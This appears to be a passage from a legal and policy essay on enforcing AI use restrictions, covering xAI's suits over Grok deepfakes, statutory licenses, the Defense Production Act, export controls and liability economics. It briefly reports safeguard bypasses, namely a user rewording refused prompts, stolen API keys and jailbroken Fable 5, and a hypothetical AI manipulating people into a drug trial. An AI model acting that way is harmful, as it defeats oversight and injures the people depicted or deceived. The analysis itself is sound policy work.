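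Companies and users also dispute whether revised terms are binding. In a separate case in San José, xAI said that users of the social network X had accepted revised terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that one plaintiff had joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future revisions, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI pointed out that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's clause, but the law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent and that the details of the screen matter a great deal.

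A developer can fix much of this by making users tick a box beside a short, clear statement. It can also close an account without proving that the user agreed to its terms, unless it has promised otherwise.

### xAI v. Harwood

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use when they wrote, but they expected that to change. On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in federal court in Texas for breaking its terms of service. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors.

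xAI's allegations are specific. It claims that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities, uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children, and wrote misleading prompts to turn them into sexually explicit images. It also says that Grok refused some requests and that he kept rewording them. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* notes that this account moves the blame from the system to the person at the keyboard. It also concedes that rewording could defeat the safeguards. Whether an ordinary user's persistence should be enough to do that is the main issue in the suits against xAI itself.

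Brittain (2026) reports in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’* that the company wants unspecified damages and an order permanently barring Harwood from Grok. xAI can close his accounts itself, but under the order he would be in contempt of court if he came back under another false name.

xAI also wants Harwood to indemnify it. Its terms make users cover losses and legal costs "arising out of or in any way related to" their use of the service, including claims by third parties over privacy or harmful content. If one of the people in the photographs sued xAI and won, xAI could pass the bill to him. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* found no sign that any of them had sued, so it was unclear what there was to pass on.

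The clause applies to any use of the service, so on its wording a user who broke no rule could owe xAI money. Courts may not enforce it that broadly. Texas courts generally refuse to make one party pay for the other's negligence unless the contract expressly requires it, and the clause Techdirt quotes does not mention xAI's negligence. This gap is serious because people suing AI companies over deepfakes often claim that the company itself failed to build adequate safeguards. A man facing prison may also be unable to pay, in which case the indemnity would not protect xAI in practice.

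In the complaint, xAI puts the number of accounts it had suspended in 2026 at 52,222. It also says that it had sent 73,604 reports to the U.S. clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and that these led to at least 244 arrests. These are the company's own figures, from a lawsuit it chose to bring. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though police may still be working on many of the reports. The counts don't measure the quality of the reports. In another suit, described by Techdirt, a young woman alleges that xAI's report about her stepfather included only the original photograph of her, and that the company did not respond when police asked for the thousands of images Grok had made from it.

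### An August suit, and an earlier one by Microsoft

In August 2026 xAI sued another user, Russell Bloodworth, a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police had arrested him in June, and he faces more than 200 charges over using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026). Schonauer (2026) reports in *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* that xAI argues he is responsible for the images.

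An indemnity would have something to cover here, because several Arkansas families are suing xAI. Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents some of them, announced its first suit connected with the photographer on July 23, before news of xAI's own suit. The timing suggests that xAI sued at least partly in response to its own legal exposure, though its claim could still be good.

The Next Web wrote that the Harwood suit was "understood to be the first" by an AI company against a user over what its system had produced, while Brittain called it one of the first. They differ largely because of a case that Microsoft filed in Virginia in December 2024, at about the time Henderson and Lemley's article appeared. Microsoft alleged that a group had used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software connect to a service, to get into its Azure OpenAI Service and make sexual images of celebrities and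 other abusive pictures. Microsoft later named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

Microsoft went to court over misuse of an AI image service well before xAI did. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes*, Microsoft accused the defendants of violating its acceptable use policy as well as U.S. law. But they had allegedly broken in with other people's keys, so they were more like intruders than customers who broke its terms. The docket lists the case under trademark law, not contract.

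xAI had also filed a contract suit in January 2026, against a woman who says Grok made sexual images of her, but that one is about where she may sue. Harwood's case thus appears to be the first in which a developer has sued its own user for breaking a limit on what people may do with its model.

In January 2025 a federal judge authorized Microsoft to seize a website that the company said was central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The order shows that a court will act quickly against people who break into an AI service, but it does not settle whether a use restriction binds an ordinary customer. No court appears to have decided that question in either of xAI's misuse cases.

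A victory for xAI might not settle the question either. If Harwood does not defend the civil case, the company could win by default without the judge considering preemption or notice. Even if he does, few judges would want to test the limits of contract law in favor of a man accused of making child sexual abuse material. A more informative case would involve a lawful use that the terms forbid, such as giving medical advice. Techdirt worries that xAI's reasoning would cover those cases too, since xAI's claim rests on a breach of the terms and not on a crime.

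### Closing accounts, suing users and releasing weights

An AI company can close an account without going to court or proving a loss, so it can act as soon as it knows what a user is doing. When a political action committee used OpenAI's model to build a clone of Dean Phillips, a U.S. presidential candidate, that could talk to voters, OpenAI banned the account of the clone's developer. Phillips was still running, and a lawsuit would probably have outlasted his campaign.

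The developer first has to notice the misuse, though, and watching users closely means reading what may be private conversations. Henderson and Lemley also found that models did not refuse requests for medical, legal or financial advice that their developers' terms restricted, so some conditions had no safeguard behind them. A banned user can also return. Moon reports that Harwood's alleged uploads ran from December 8, 2025 to February 18, 2026, on two accounts. If that is right, account control either took more than ten weeks to stop him or did not stop him before the police did. Account control works much better against a business that has given its real name and needs the service than against someone who can sign up again with a new email address.

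xAI has reportedly sued only two users for making sexual images, compared with more than 52,000 accounts suspended. Both men had been arrested before xAI sued them, so the company did not need the courts to identify them. Most people who lose an account are unlikely to be worth the cost of suing, and those who do the most harm may already be in custody or, like most of the developers Microsoft named, live abroad. The two suits could still deter users who hear about them, but a claim for damages probably won't deter someone willing to risk a long prison sentence.

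Neither method works well for open weights, because the developer has no accounts to close and may never learn who is breaking the license. When the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023, the company sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies. It gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

The license can still influence companies that have a reputation to protect and want to stay within its terms. It has had less effect on the people it was most needed to restrain. Stable Diffusion's license forbids using the model to harass others, but Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued any of the many people who used it to make sexual images without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website operators who had modified open models for that purpose.

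## Statutory licenses: use on terms set by law, without the owner's consent

Private license terms work only to the extent that a developer can refuse customers. A statutory license, also called a compulsory license, takes that power from the owner. The legislature sets the conditions for using the owner's property, and anyone who meets them may use it without the owner's consent. This is a liability rule under which public officials set the price.

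A permit is also called a license, but it adds someone who can refuse a use, such as the official who issues driver's licenses, whereas a statutory license removes the owner's power to refuse.

### Recording someone else's song

Under American law, a band can record its own version of a published song without the songwriter's agreement. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Compulsory License for Making and Distributing Phonorecords Other Than Digital Phonorecord Deliveries* explains the procedure for vinyl, CDs and other physical copies. Anyone can use the license once the copyright owner has allowed a recording of the song to be distributed to the American public. The band has to notify the owner within 30 days after making its copies and before distributing any. It then pays royalties and sends an account every month. If public records do not identify the owner, the band files its notice with the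 Copyright Office instead.

The Copyright Royalty Judges, officials at the Library of Congress, set the rate. For 2027 it is 13.6 cents per copy or 2.62 cents per minute of playing time, whichever is larger, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026). A band that makes 10,000 copies of a four-minute song therefore owes $1,360. The songwriter cannot insist on more or refuse a band she dislikes. The two sides may still negotiate, but the band has no reason to pay more than the official rate, so in practice the rate is a ceiling.

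The songwriter still has some control. Nobody can use the license until she has authorized a first recording, so she can keep an unreleased song to herself. The band may rearrange the song to suit its style, but it needs her permission to change the basic melody or the song's fundamental character. It also needs her permission to make copies for jukeboxes, broadcasting or background music. The license covers only the song, so copying someone else's recording of it requires the recording owner's permission.

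### Government use of patents

The federal government has a broader power over patented inventions under a provision of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases* (section 1498). It can use or manufacture an invention without the owner's permission, and the owner's remedy is to sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation". A contractor working for the government with its authorization has the same protection, so the owner cannot stop a private factory from filling a government order.

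Unlike the band, the government does not know the price when it starts, and the owner has to go to court to have it set. Independent inventors, nonprofits and small companies can recover their legal costs, but usually not if the government's position was "substantially justified". That exception no longer applies once a case has been pending for more than ten years, which suggests that Congress expected some cases to last that long.

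Most of the public debate about section 1498 concerns medicines. In the summer of 2020, a shortage forced doctors and patients to ration remdesivir, a COVID-19 treatment. A guide from the Engelberg Center at New York University argues that the government could use section 1498 to deal with such shortages. In 2005, Senator Chuck Schumer called for using it to get generic versions of the flu drug Tamiflu. The advocacy group KEI, which has collected such proposals, worries that the people making them do not always give enough thought to how hard it is to set the compensation. Pricing an unfamiliar use of AI will probably be harder than pricing a drug.

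### A statutory license for AI models

Suppose a legislature wrote a statutory license for AI. Any business could use any model that its developer already sells, provided that the business verified its users' identities, screened their requests with an approved filter, kept records for inspectors, reported serious incidents and paid a rate set by a panel of judges. The developer could not turn the business away or add its own conditions. A hospital could use a model for diagnosis even if the developer's terms forbade medical uses, as long as it met the listed duties, which might include having a doctor check every result.

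This scheme is hypothetical. California's deepfake statute and the EU's AI Act forbid certain conduct or impose duties on suppliers, but neither entitles a customer to use a model at a set price.

The scheme would also have to do more than the song and patent licenses do. A band makes its own recording, and a drug manufacturer can work from a published patent, so in both cases the law only has to stop the owner from blocking the use. But the hospital can use a model on a developer's servers only if the developer runs it, so the legislature would have to order the developer to provide a continuing service. With open-weight models, the hospital could run the model itself, and the license would mainly cancel the developer's use restrictions, which may already be legally weak.

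A statutory license would stop developers from blocking worthwhile uses by demanding too much money. It would also make the terms uniform, whereas a business that builds on three companies' models now has three acceptable use policies to follow. Legislators would write the safety conditions in public, and people at risk of harm could lobby and vote. That would meet part of Henderson and Lemley's objection to letting companies decide which uses of AI are bad.

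But the developer's veto is also a safeguard. Imagine a licensed company that meets every listed duty, but whose requests over several weeks begin to look like steps toward making a dangerous pathogen. Today the developer can close the account on suspicion. Under the license, it would have to show that the company had broken one of the listed duties. The song license gives a rough idea of how slow this could be. An owner who has not received her royalties must give the band 30 days to fix the problem before the license ends, though that delay does her little harm. A legislature could let AI developers suspend customers immediately in an emergency, but a broader definition of emergency would restore more of the veto.

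It would also have to decide whether a model's trained refusals count as added conditions. If they do, the developer might have to remove them for every licensee. If they do not, the developer could train the model to refuse whatever its terms used to forbid, and the license would achieve little.

Official terms are slow to change, too. According to the Federal Register (2025), the judges adopted the song rates for 2024 through 2027 in December 2022. Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) describes the proposals streaming services have filed for 2028 through 2032. Between these proceedings, the rate for records and downloads changes only with consumer prices. That is good enough for songs, but a list of AI safety duties could be out of date within months, and no price index measures how dangerous a new model is. The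 legislature could let an agency revise the list, which would help, but a developer can still change its own policy faster than an agency can change a rule.

Setting the price may be the hardest part. When the judges price songs, they can use private deals and sales figures, and a mistake of a cent does little damage. Suppose 1,000 licensed businesses use AI in a way that could, very rarely, cause a disaster costing $10 billion. The right fee depends on how likely the disaster is, which might still be unknown after ten years.

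| Chance of disaster per business per year | Yearly fee per business that covers the expected harm | Chance of ten years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 99% |

After ten years without a disaster, all three rows would still be believable, although the highest fee is 100 times the lowest. Kaplow and Shavell's defense of liability rules requires the price to be right only on average, but here nobody knows the average. Song royalties go to the songwriter, whereas a fee paid to the developer would not help the victims of a disaster. The legislature could direct the money to a compensation fund, but a flat fee would still give businesses no reason to take more care than the listed duties required.

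### The Defense Production Act

The existing American law closest to a statutory license for AI is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In February 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that the government would then have used the software without the company's agreement.

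*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the relevant part of the Act, Title I, into two kinds of power. The first lets the government make a company fill its orders before anyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. The second lets the president make a company accept and perform a contract, and lets him allocate materials and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

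An order of the second kind resembles the hypothetical license because the company cannot simply refuse. But only the government benefits, and the president decides case by case. The order would not include safety duties to replace the ones the developer had written, although the laws that already govern the military would still apply.

Whether the government could have forced Anthropic to comply depends on what it demanded. It might have demanded the existing model without the contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could argue that this is the same product, since the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. A federal regulation supports Anthropic's argument by letting a company, by default,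 reject an order for an item it does not supply.

The regulation also lets a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". So even if a judge agreed with the government that the limits were only terms, Anthropic could argue that the government was refusing its regular terms. But the Commerce Department can override either ground for rejection, and the government could rely on the allocation power instead. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Rozenshtein cites, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government.

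The government could also have demanded a version of Claude retrained to remove its refusals, which looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Defense Production Act lets them order goods a company does not normally make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has argued that Congress would need to say so clearly. The government has a textual argument, since the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge in New York rejected. The government would have a stronger case than the FBI did, because the Act expressly grants a power to compel, while the FBI relied on a general procedural statute. Forced retraining might also violate the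 First Amendment if a developer's training choices count as speech, which courts have not settled.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that removing trained safeguards produces a fundamentally different system, whose behavior in high-stakes settings is unpredictable. That supports treating a retrained Claude as a new product, but they probably overstate the difference. As they note, Anthropic had already fine-tuned Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions, for national security customers. The government could cite Claude Gov as evidence that Anthropic adapts its model for particular customers. Anthropic could answer that the two limits in dispute had always applied to its government customers too.

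A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, because disobeying the Act can be a crime. No court had to choose between these readings in February because the administration apparently dropped the threat within days, according to Lawfare.

Congress may narrow Title I of the Defense Production Act. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would limit its use to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president declares national emergencies himself, so the limit might not be very tight. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its stopgap funding bill. In October the Trump administration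 was still invoking the Act, to increase fuel production, according to CBS News's *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

### A set fee for anyone's likeness

A legislature could also create a statutory license that lets anyone make a synthetic version of another person's voice or appearance by sending a notice and paying a set fee.

A statutory license to imitate voices might be tolerable for a singer who already sells recordings. It would go further than the song license, which lets a band perform her song but not copy her recorded voice. Still, she would mostly lose income, and the market for recordings would give officials some evidence for setting the fee. The legislature could also borrow limits from the song license, barring imitation until she had released a recording and barring uses that changed the character of her work. She might still object strongly to an imitation of her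 voice in a campaign advertisement for a politician she despises, and royalties would not meet that objection.

If the same rules applied to sexual images, a man could notify a woman he has never met, pay the fee and lawfully make a sexual picture of her. The notice that protects a songwriter's income would injure her further. Limiting the license to depictions of people who have already released sexual images of themselves would not solve this, because an adult performer who has published such pictures has not agreed to appear in whatever scene a stranger asks an AI model for.

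Raising the fee to match California's highest statutory damages would not solve the problem, because a man who paid it would still be acting legally, unlike one who pays damages. Unless the fee were high enough to amount to a ban, some rich man might value the picture at more than the fee, and under an efficiency test that could count as a reason to let him have it. Few people would accept this, because they think he needs the woman's consent however much he would pay.

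## Direct regulation, and laws that work through private contracts

Direct regulation binds people whether or not they have signed a contract. Someone who breaks a rule may have to pay a fine, but unlike the fee for a statutory license, the fine doesn't make the act lawful. Legislatures and agencies regulate AI in four main ways.

| Kind of rule | What it does | AI example in force |
|---|---|---|
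| Ban | Forbids an act or a product | The EU's ban on AI systems intended for making intimate images without consent |
| Performance standard | Sets a result and leaves the method to the company | The same EU law's demand for reasonable and adequate safeguards in general systems that could make such images |
| Permit | Forbids an activity until an official approves it | None for AI models in general in the United States |
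| Disclosure duty | Makes a company publish information or attach it to a product | California's AI Transparency Act, on marking AI-generated content |

The EU's safeguards rule counts as a performance standard because a company can filter images, clean its training data or do something else, as long as the result is adequate. The company can therefore choose the cheapest method that works, but it cannot be sure in advance that a court will find that method adequate.

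A permit requirement gives an official the kind of veto that a property rule gives an owner. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems. The United States has not done so. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before their release, lasting up to 30 days, and stated that it created no licensing requirement.

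The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but its power to restrict the model afterwards gives them a reason to satisfy the Commission before release.

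### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department came close to creating a permit for one company's models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Within days, there were reports that people could bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. On June 12 the department placed both models under export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. It ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and gave it 90 minutes to comply.

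Anthropic had no way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off worldwide. On June 26 the department let a limited group of vetted users access Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. HSF Kramer describes the restrictions as the first use of export controls to limit foreign access to advanced AI models.

The order shows that officials can move much faster than legislatures. But the government had not published any standard for how strong Fable 5's safeguards had to be, and Anthropic had already given officials a preview of the model and worked with them to reduce the risks. Nationality was also a poor test for a hacking risk. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American hacker could have kept access while a Canadian law firm lost it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government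 over the loss of access.

### Lawsuits after the harm or rules before it

The usual alternative to regulation is liability, which lets people do as they like but makes them pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better.

| Question | Damages do better if | Regulation does better if |
|---|---|---|
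| Who knows the risk? | Companies know more than officials | Officials know more than companies |
| Can the injurer pay? | It can pay for all the harm it might do | The harm could exceed its assets |
| Will anyone sue? | Victims know who harmed them and have enough reason to sue | The harm is scattered, delayed or hard to trace |
| What does each system cost to run? | Few companies do harm, so courts see few cases | Lawsuits would be numerous or expensive |

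Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applied the four questions to chatbots. In his main example, a lawyer named Jack asks ChatGPT to compare American and European law on buying stolen goods in good faith. The answer greatly overstates how similar they are, Jack puts it in a brief, and his client suffers. The client has no contract with OpenAI, so her loss is an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction.

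On the first question, Sarel argues that developers know more than officials about the available precautions and their cost. This favors damages, because a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows. But developers don't yet understand some of the worst risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and have to test for them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating harms and disclosing what they find. A regulator can order them to run the tests. A legislature could instead impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate, though Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough.

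On the second question, Sarel favors damages only if the developer can afford to pay them. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer choosing among three safety programs when a disaster would cost $200 billion. To see how insolvency affects the choice, suppose this developer is worth $10 billion and must pay for any disaster until its money runs out.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment |
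|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $10 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, with a total cost of $400 million including expected harm. But the advanced program has the lowest total cost for the developer, at $100 million, so the developer accepts a risk of disaster five times as high. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule, under which a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, gives developers a better incentive than a rule that makes them pay regardless. That is generally true, but a negligence rule isn't enough here, because the comprehensive program alone would cost the developer $200 million. The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so they face this problem only with even larger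 disasters.

Insolvency can also make a developer more reckless. A developer that has already caused a harm that will bankrupt it has little left to lose, and may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Sarel thinks the third question favors regulation, because false information from a chatbot can spread widely without harming any one person enough to justify a lawsuit, and the model may have changed by the time somebody sues. Contracts can also make it harder to hold developers liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, complains in a model bill on product liability that developers routinely use their business contracts to shift liability to downstream companies, which have little ability to test the underlying model. Jack's client has not signed such a contract, but she would still have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care.

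Regulation usually costs more to run than liability, because officials check companies whether or not they have done any harm, while courts deal only with those that somebody sues (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). Sarel adds that a developer might move its servers to a country with weaker rules. This worry seems overstated, since the EU's rules cover companies that sell into its market from elsewhere, and suing a foreign company is also hard.

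Sarel finds that three of the four questions lean toward damages, but this result depends heavily on his example, a wrong answer that costs one client money. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, the developer might be unable to pay and the victims might never learn that AI was involved, so the second and third questions would favor regulation.

In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combining regulation with liability is generally better than using either alone. Regulation on its own falls short because officials know too little, and liability on its own falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. With both in place, the legal minimum can be lower than it would be without lawsuits, since the risk of being sued gives companies with unusually risky products a reason to do more than the minimum.

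### When a disaster is too large for damages

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, modeled products that act partly on their own, such as self-driving cars. These products cause ordinary accidents and carry a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Chen and Hua found that making companies pay more than the harm caused by ordinary accidents can help, because it discourages them from giving a product too much autonomy.

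Suppose a product causes $10 million of ordinary accidents a year and has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is also $10 million a year. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $100,000 a year for disasters. Doubling the damages for ordinary accidents raises its expected bill to about $20 million a year, close to the total expected harm. If more autonomy makes both kinds of harm more likely, the company then has roughly the right incentive to limit autonomy.

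The method also works when safety research reduces both risks together, a condition that Hua (2024), in a seminar abstract for *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, calls "balanced." It fails for research aimed only at disasters. A project that halved the disaster risk in the example would save society $5 million a year but the company only $50,000, and doubling the damages for ordinary accidents would not narrow that gap. In the published version, Chen and Hua conclude that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better in such cases.

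A court could instead base the extra damages on the disaster risk itself. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. One example is a system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial because it can't recruit enough honestly. A developer would then save money by reducing the larger risk. But a jury would have to estimate that risk with as little evidence as a legislature has when setting a license fee. Some disasters may also happen without a smaller accident first to give warning.

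### A weak rule for the wrong company

Officials also have to decide which companies a rule should cover. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a developer that builds a general model and a specialist company that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue, the developer does some safety work, and the specialist adds more. The paper assumes that safer products earn more and that each company cares only about its own profit.

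In the simplest version of their model, suppose the product earns $8 million for each point of safety, and the two companies split this equally. One point costs a company $1 million to add, two points cost $4 million and three cost $9 million. Each company adds two points, because a third would cost it another $5 million and earn it only $4 million. The product reaches four points, and each company makes a profit of $12 million.

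Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 3.8 points and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop all its safety work, because the specialist will have to reach 3.8 alone. The developer's profit rises to $15.2 million, while the specialist's falls to $0.76 million. The product ends up with 3.8 points instead of 4, so the rule has made it less safe. If the companies renegotiate the split so that their profits are equal, each makes about $8 million, but the developer still does no safety work.

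A better rule covers both companies. If the law requires 2.5 points from the developer and 5 in the finished product, safety rises to 5 and each company makes $13.75 million with an equal split of revenue. Neither would have done this much voluntarily, because each pays the whole cost of its own work and gets only half of the revenue. Under the rule, each can count on the other to do its part.

Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule can backfire in a wide range of settings if, without the rule, the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit. But their model assumes strict enforcement and lets the specialist make up for whatever the developer leaves out. If downstream companies are as poorly equipped as the Future of Life Institute says, a downstream rule might keep some products off the market instead of making them slightly worse. A developer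 that sells the same model to many industries may also keep up its safety work for customers the rule doesn't cover. The result is a reason to be wary of rules that cover only downstream companies, though it comes from theory, not data on an actual law.

### The license clause California requires

California's AI Transparency Act regulates developers directly and uses their contracts to reach the companies that license their systems. Developers must put hidden markers, called "latent disclosures," in the content their systems generate so that people can identify and trace it. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add these markers. If the developer learns that the licensee has removed that ability, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A 2025 amendment delayed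 the Act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

The clause looks like an ordinary private license term, but the developer cannot waive it for a favored customer. The legislature sets the term's content and when the developer must act on it, and leaves the developer to deal with the licensee.

This may avoid part of the problem Henderson and Lemley found with private license terms, which may have little force if the developer owns no copyright in its model. The Act itself requires the licensee to stop, so the duty doesn't rest only on the contract. The Act is much less useful for open-weight models, because revoking a license does not delete anyone's copy. The duty to revoke also begins only when the developer knows about the change, which gives the developer a reason not to check. Henderson and Lemley also note that many people doubt whether anyone can reliably label AI-generated content.

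In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, considered going further. One option it listed was for the government to review and approve model licenses before developers release the weights. That would combine a permit with a private license, and officials would have to judge whether the terms were strict enough.

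### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed letting developers choose among private overseers. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and the bodies could compete over cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A certified developer would be protected from tort suits over what its users did with its models. Developers that opted out would face lawsuits as they do now. The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection claims, and the scheme would exclude physical products such as self-driving cars.

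The burden would fall mainly on third parties. If a user made a sexual image of a girl at his school, she could not sue a certified developer in tort for failing to prevent it. She could still sue the user, but he might have no money.

More generally, Sarel argues that if compliance excuses a company from liability, a company that could cheaply do more than the standard requires has no reason to, because it gets the same protection either way. By contrast, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes, and that the fear of unpredictable lawsuits can stop companies from doing things that would benefit many other people. If officials can learn in advance how risky a company is and set standards accordingly, compliance should sometimes end its liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

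A reduced penalty seems the better choice for AI. Nobody knows the risks of advanced models well enough for a certificate to prove that a developer has done all it should. A developer that still had to pay something would also have a reason to keep looking for problems.

### Capture, delay and rules that age

Critics of regulation often warn about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Ball thinks a single central regulator would be a poor choice, partly for reasons of political economy. Competing certifiers would make it harder for one company to win over the whole system, but they might compete for customers by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the certifiers.

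Independent testers already have some of the same problem. Ramakrishnan notes that many of them used to work at the companies whose models they test, and that they depend on those companies for access. A law guaranteeing access would remove one reason for leniency, but friendships and the shares that some former employees still hold would remain.

Another objection is that governments act too slowly. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable 5's release, so delay is not inevitable, but an agency that moves that fast may not have worked out what it wants. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a way to rely less on officials by making AI companies share any part of a loss that the responsible company cannot pay, which would give them a reason to watch each other. They probably know more than an agency about one another's safety practices, but as competitors they might use safety complaints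 against each other or agree to keep quiet.

Some people accept that governments can act but think it is too early for detailed rules. Ramakrishnan took that view in 2024, when he wrote that AI safety was too poorly understood and that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging, and he now wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and let independent parties check the work. Ball's scheme would leave that choice to the developer.

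Rules can also go out of date. Many proposals apply only to models above some threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Ball notes that these thresholds would have missed some of the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Thresholds can also become too broad, because a small company may be able to afford in a few years a model that only the richest companies could build today. He proposes regulating the leading companies as a whole, including their internal practices and all their models. The rules would then still apply if training methods changed, but they could miss a newcomer that built a powerful model cheaply.

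## Transaction costs: how many agreements each approach needs

Public rules cost money to write and enforce. Private agreements also cost money, because people have to find each other, bargain and check that everyone keeps the bargain. The standard account of these costs is *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), by the economist Ronald Coase.

### Coase's third steer

Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighboring farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, he will keep a third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to keep only two steers, so he gives up $3 by keeping the third. Because the third steer costs him $3 under either law, he keeps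 the same number of steers, and the law changes only who pays whom.

Bargaining also leads the two men to the cheapest precaution. A fence costs $9 a year and four steers would destroy 10 tons of crops, so the fence is then cheaper than the lost crops.

The Coase theorem, as Medema (2020) states it, holds that if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, they will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. The law still has to assign those rights, as Coase pointed out, because otherwise the parties have nothing to trade.

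Showing that the outcome will be the same whoever starts with the right requires more conditions. One of Medema's is that a lack of money must not stop people from acting on what they value. Suppose using a woman's face is worth $10,000 to a company. She would want at least $50,000 to allow it and has $2,000 in savings. If she holds the right, the company won't pay enough to get her consent. If the company holds it, she cannot afford to stop the use. In either case, no trade would help both sides, so both outcomes count as efficient, but they are very different for her.

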